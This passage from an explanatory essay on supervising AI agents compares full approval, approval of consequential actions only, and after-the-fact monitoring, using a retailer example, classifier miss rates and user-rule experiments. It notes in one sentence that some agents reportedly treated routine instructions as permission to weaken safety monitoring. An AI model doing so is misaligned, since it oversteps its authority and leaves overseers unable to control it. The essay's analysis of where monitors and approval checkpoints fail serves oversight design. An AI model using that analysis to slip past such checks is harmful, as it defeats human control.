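Laws about particular decisions also still apply when an agent makes the decision. An employer that uses an agent to reject job applicants has the same duties as one that uses a scoring program, including oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act once that article takes effect for hiring.

### What frameworks for agents ask for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and to define significant checkpoints that require a person's approval. This is closer to having a person approve a few important actions than every action, and each organisation chooses its own checkpoints.

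*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models, along with 12 regulations and standards. It found that authors often call for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

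*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for banks and other financial firms, argues that when people approve an agent's actions only as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the firm's policy claims. It recommends that a firm claiming human approval present evidence beyond the existence of an approval button, such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposed action, and whether the screen shows the action's consequences. The firm should also test its reviewers with planted errors.

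According to The Decoder, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic would benefit if governments followed this advice, but its own test results and those of Hossain and colleagues support the argument.

### Three ways to supervise 500 actions

Suppose a retailer's agent takes 500 actions a day, and all but five are routine, such as looking up an order or drafting a note. In the five consequential actions, the agent emails a customer, pays a supplier, deletes old records, publishes a new price and gives a contractor access to a folder. One percent is a realistic share, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its developer interface were irreversible.

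In a month of twenty working days, the agent takes 100 consequential actions, and we assume that ten of them are harmful. Four are emails or payments, which nobody can take back. The retailer could reverse the other six by restoring a backup or changing a setting.

If an employee must approve all 500 actions and spends ten seconds on each, the work takes 83 minutes a day. If the employee catches dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, at 17 percent for the first 50 prompts of the day and 5 percent after that, the average is about 6 percent, and the employee stops fewer than one of the ten dangerous actions. Spending a full minute on each prompt might help, but it would take more than eight hours a day.

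If the employee approves only the consequential actions, five minutes for each comes to 25 minutes a day. But a harmful action reaches the employee only if somebody or something has marked it as consequential. The earlier formula for the errors that review stops therefore needs another term:

harmful actions stopped = H × s × d × a

Here H is the number of harmful actions and s is the share of them that the filter sends to a person. As before, d is the chance that the person notices the problem and a is the chance that they act on it. Anthropic's classifier caught 83 percent of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent. If the retailer's filter does equally well and the employee refuses half of the harmful actions it sends them, together they stop about four of the ten.

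Under the third arrangement, the agent acts immediately, and the employee watches and can stop it or undo what it has done. Suppose the employee spends half an hour a day on the log and notices 70 percent of the harmful actions. The employee undoes about four of the six reversible ones but cannot undo the emails and payments, which have already gone out.

| Arrangement | Time per day | Harm stopped or undone, of 10 | What it depends on |
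|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 500 | 83 minutes | fewer than 1 | Attention that lasts through hundreds of prompts |
| Approve the five | 25 minutes | about 4 | A filter that recognises consequential actions |
| Monitor, stop or undo | 30 minutes | about 4 | A clear log, and actions that are reversible |

The rates are assumptions, some borrowed from very different settings, and the retailer's results could easily differ. Without backups, the employee who monitors would undo far less. If the filter caught only 40 percent of the harmful actions, requiring approval for the five would stop about two harmful actions. Requiring approval for everything works badly unless people can stay alert for far longer than Anthropic's testers did.

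The retailer can also combine the last two by having the employee approve emails and payments in advance and monitor everything else. Under the same assumptions, this gives about six of the ten and takes 40 minutes a day. It works better because it reserves approval for actions where a later correction is useless.

### Who decides which actions are consequential

If a person approves only the consequential actions, whoever decides which actions count as consequential has a good deal of power. For coding agents, this is mostly the developer. Anthropic supplies its classifier with more than twenty default rules, which block actions such as deleting shared data, sending code to outsiders or switching off logs. Customers can change these rules. Because the same command may publish code to a company's private store or to the whole internet, the classifier checks where the code is going and what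 the user asked for as well as the type of command.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Agents can make the same mistake. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

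Leaving the list to users did not work well in Yan's experiment. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions at the moment of action. They then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked about every action. Overall, they blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent in the other group.

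The reason is unclear, but writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The rules also determined which prompts appeared, so the groups saw different ones and their approval rates are not strictly comparable. A third group, for whom a model approved the safest actions, saw ten prompts instead of 18 and blocked 54 percent. So showing people fewer prompts did not by itself make them stricter about the ones that remained. An employee whose approvals are cut from 500 a day to five still needs the time and information to judge those five.

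A company that writes its own list of actions needing approval also has a reason to keep it short, because every approval takes staff time and delays the agent. If a law required a person to approve "consequential" actions and let the company define the term, the company could comply by counting very few actions as consequential. An employee might then review every approval request carefully and still never see an action that causes harm.

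An inspector would have trouble finding such gaps by sampling. In the retailer's case, a filter that recognises 83 percent of harmful actions lets fewer than two a month through, among about 9,900 routine ones. An inspector who checked 400 of all these actions at random would have only about a 7 percent chance of finding even one harmful action. It would be more practical to run a planted-error audit on the filter and count how many of the planted dangerous actions it sends to a person.
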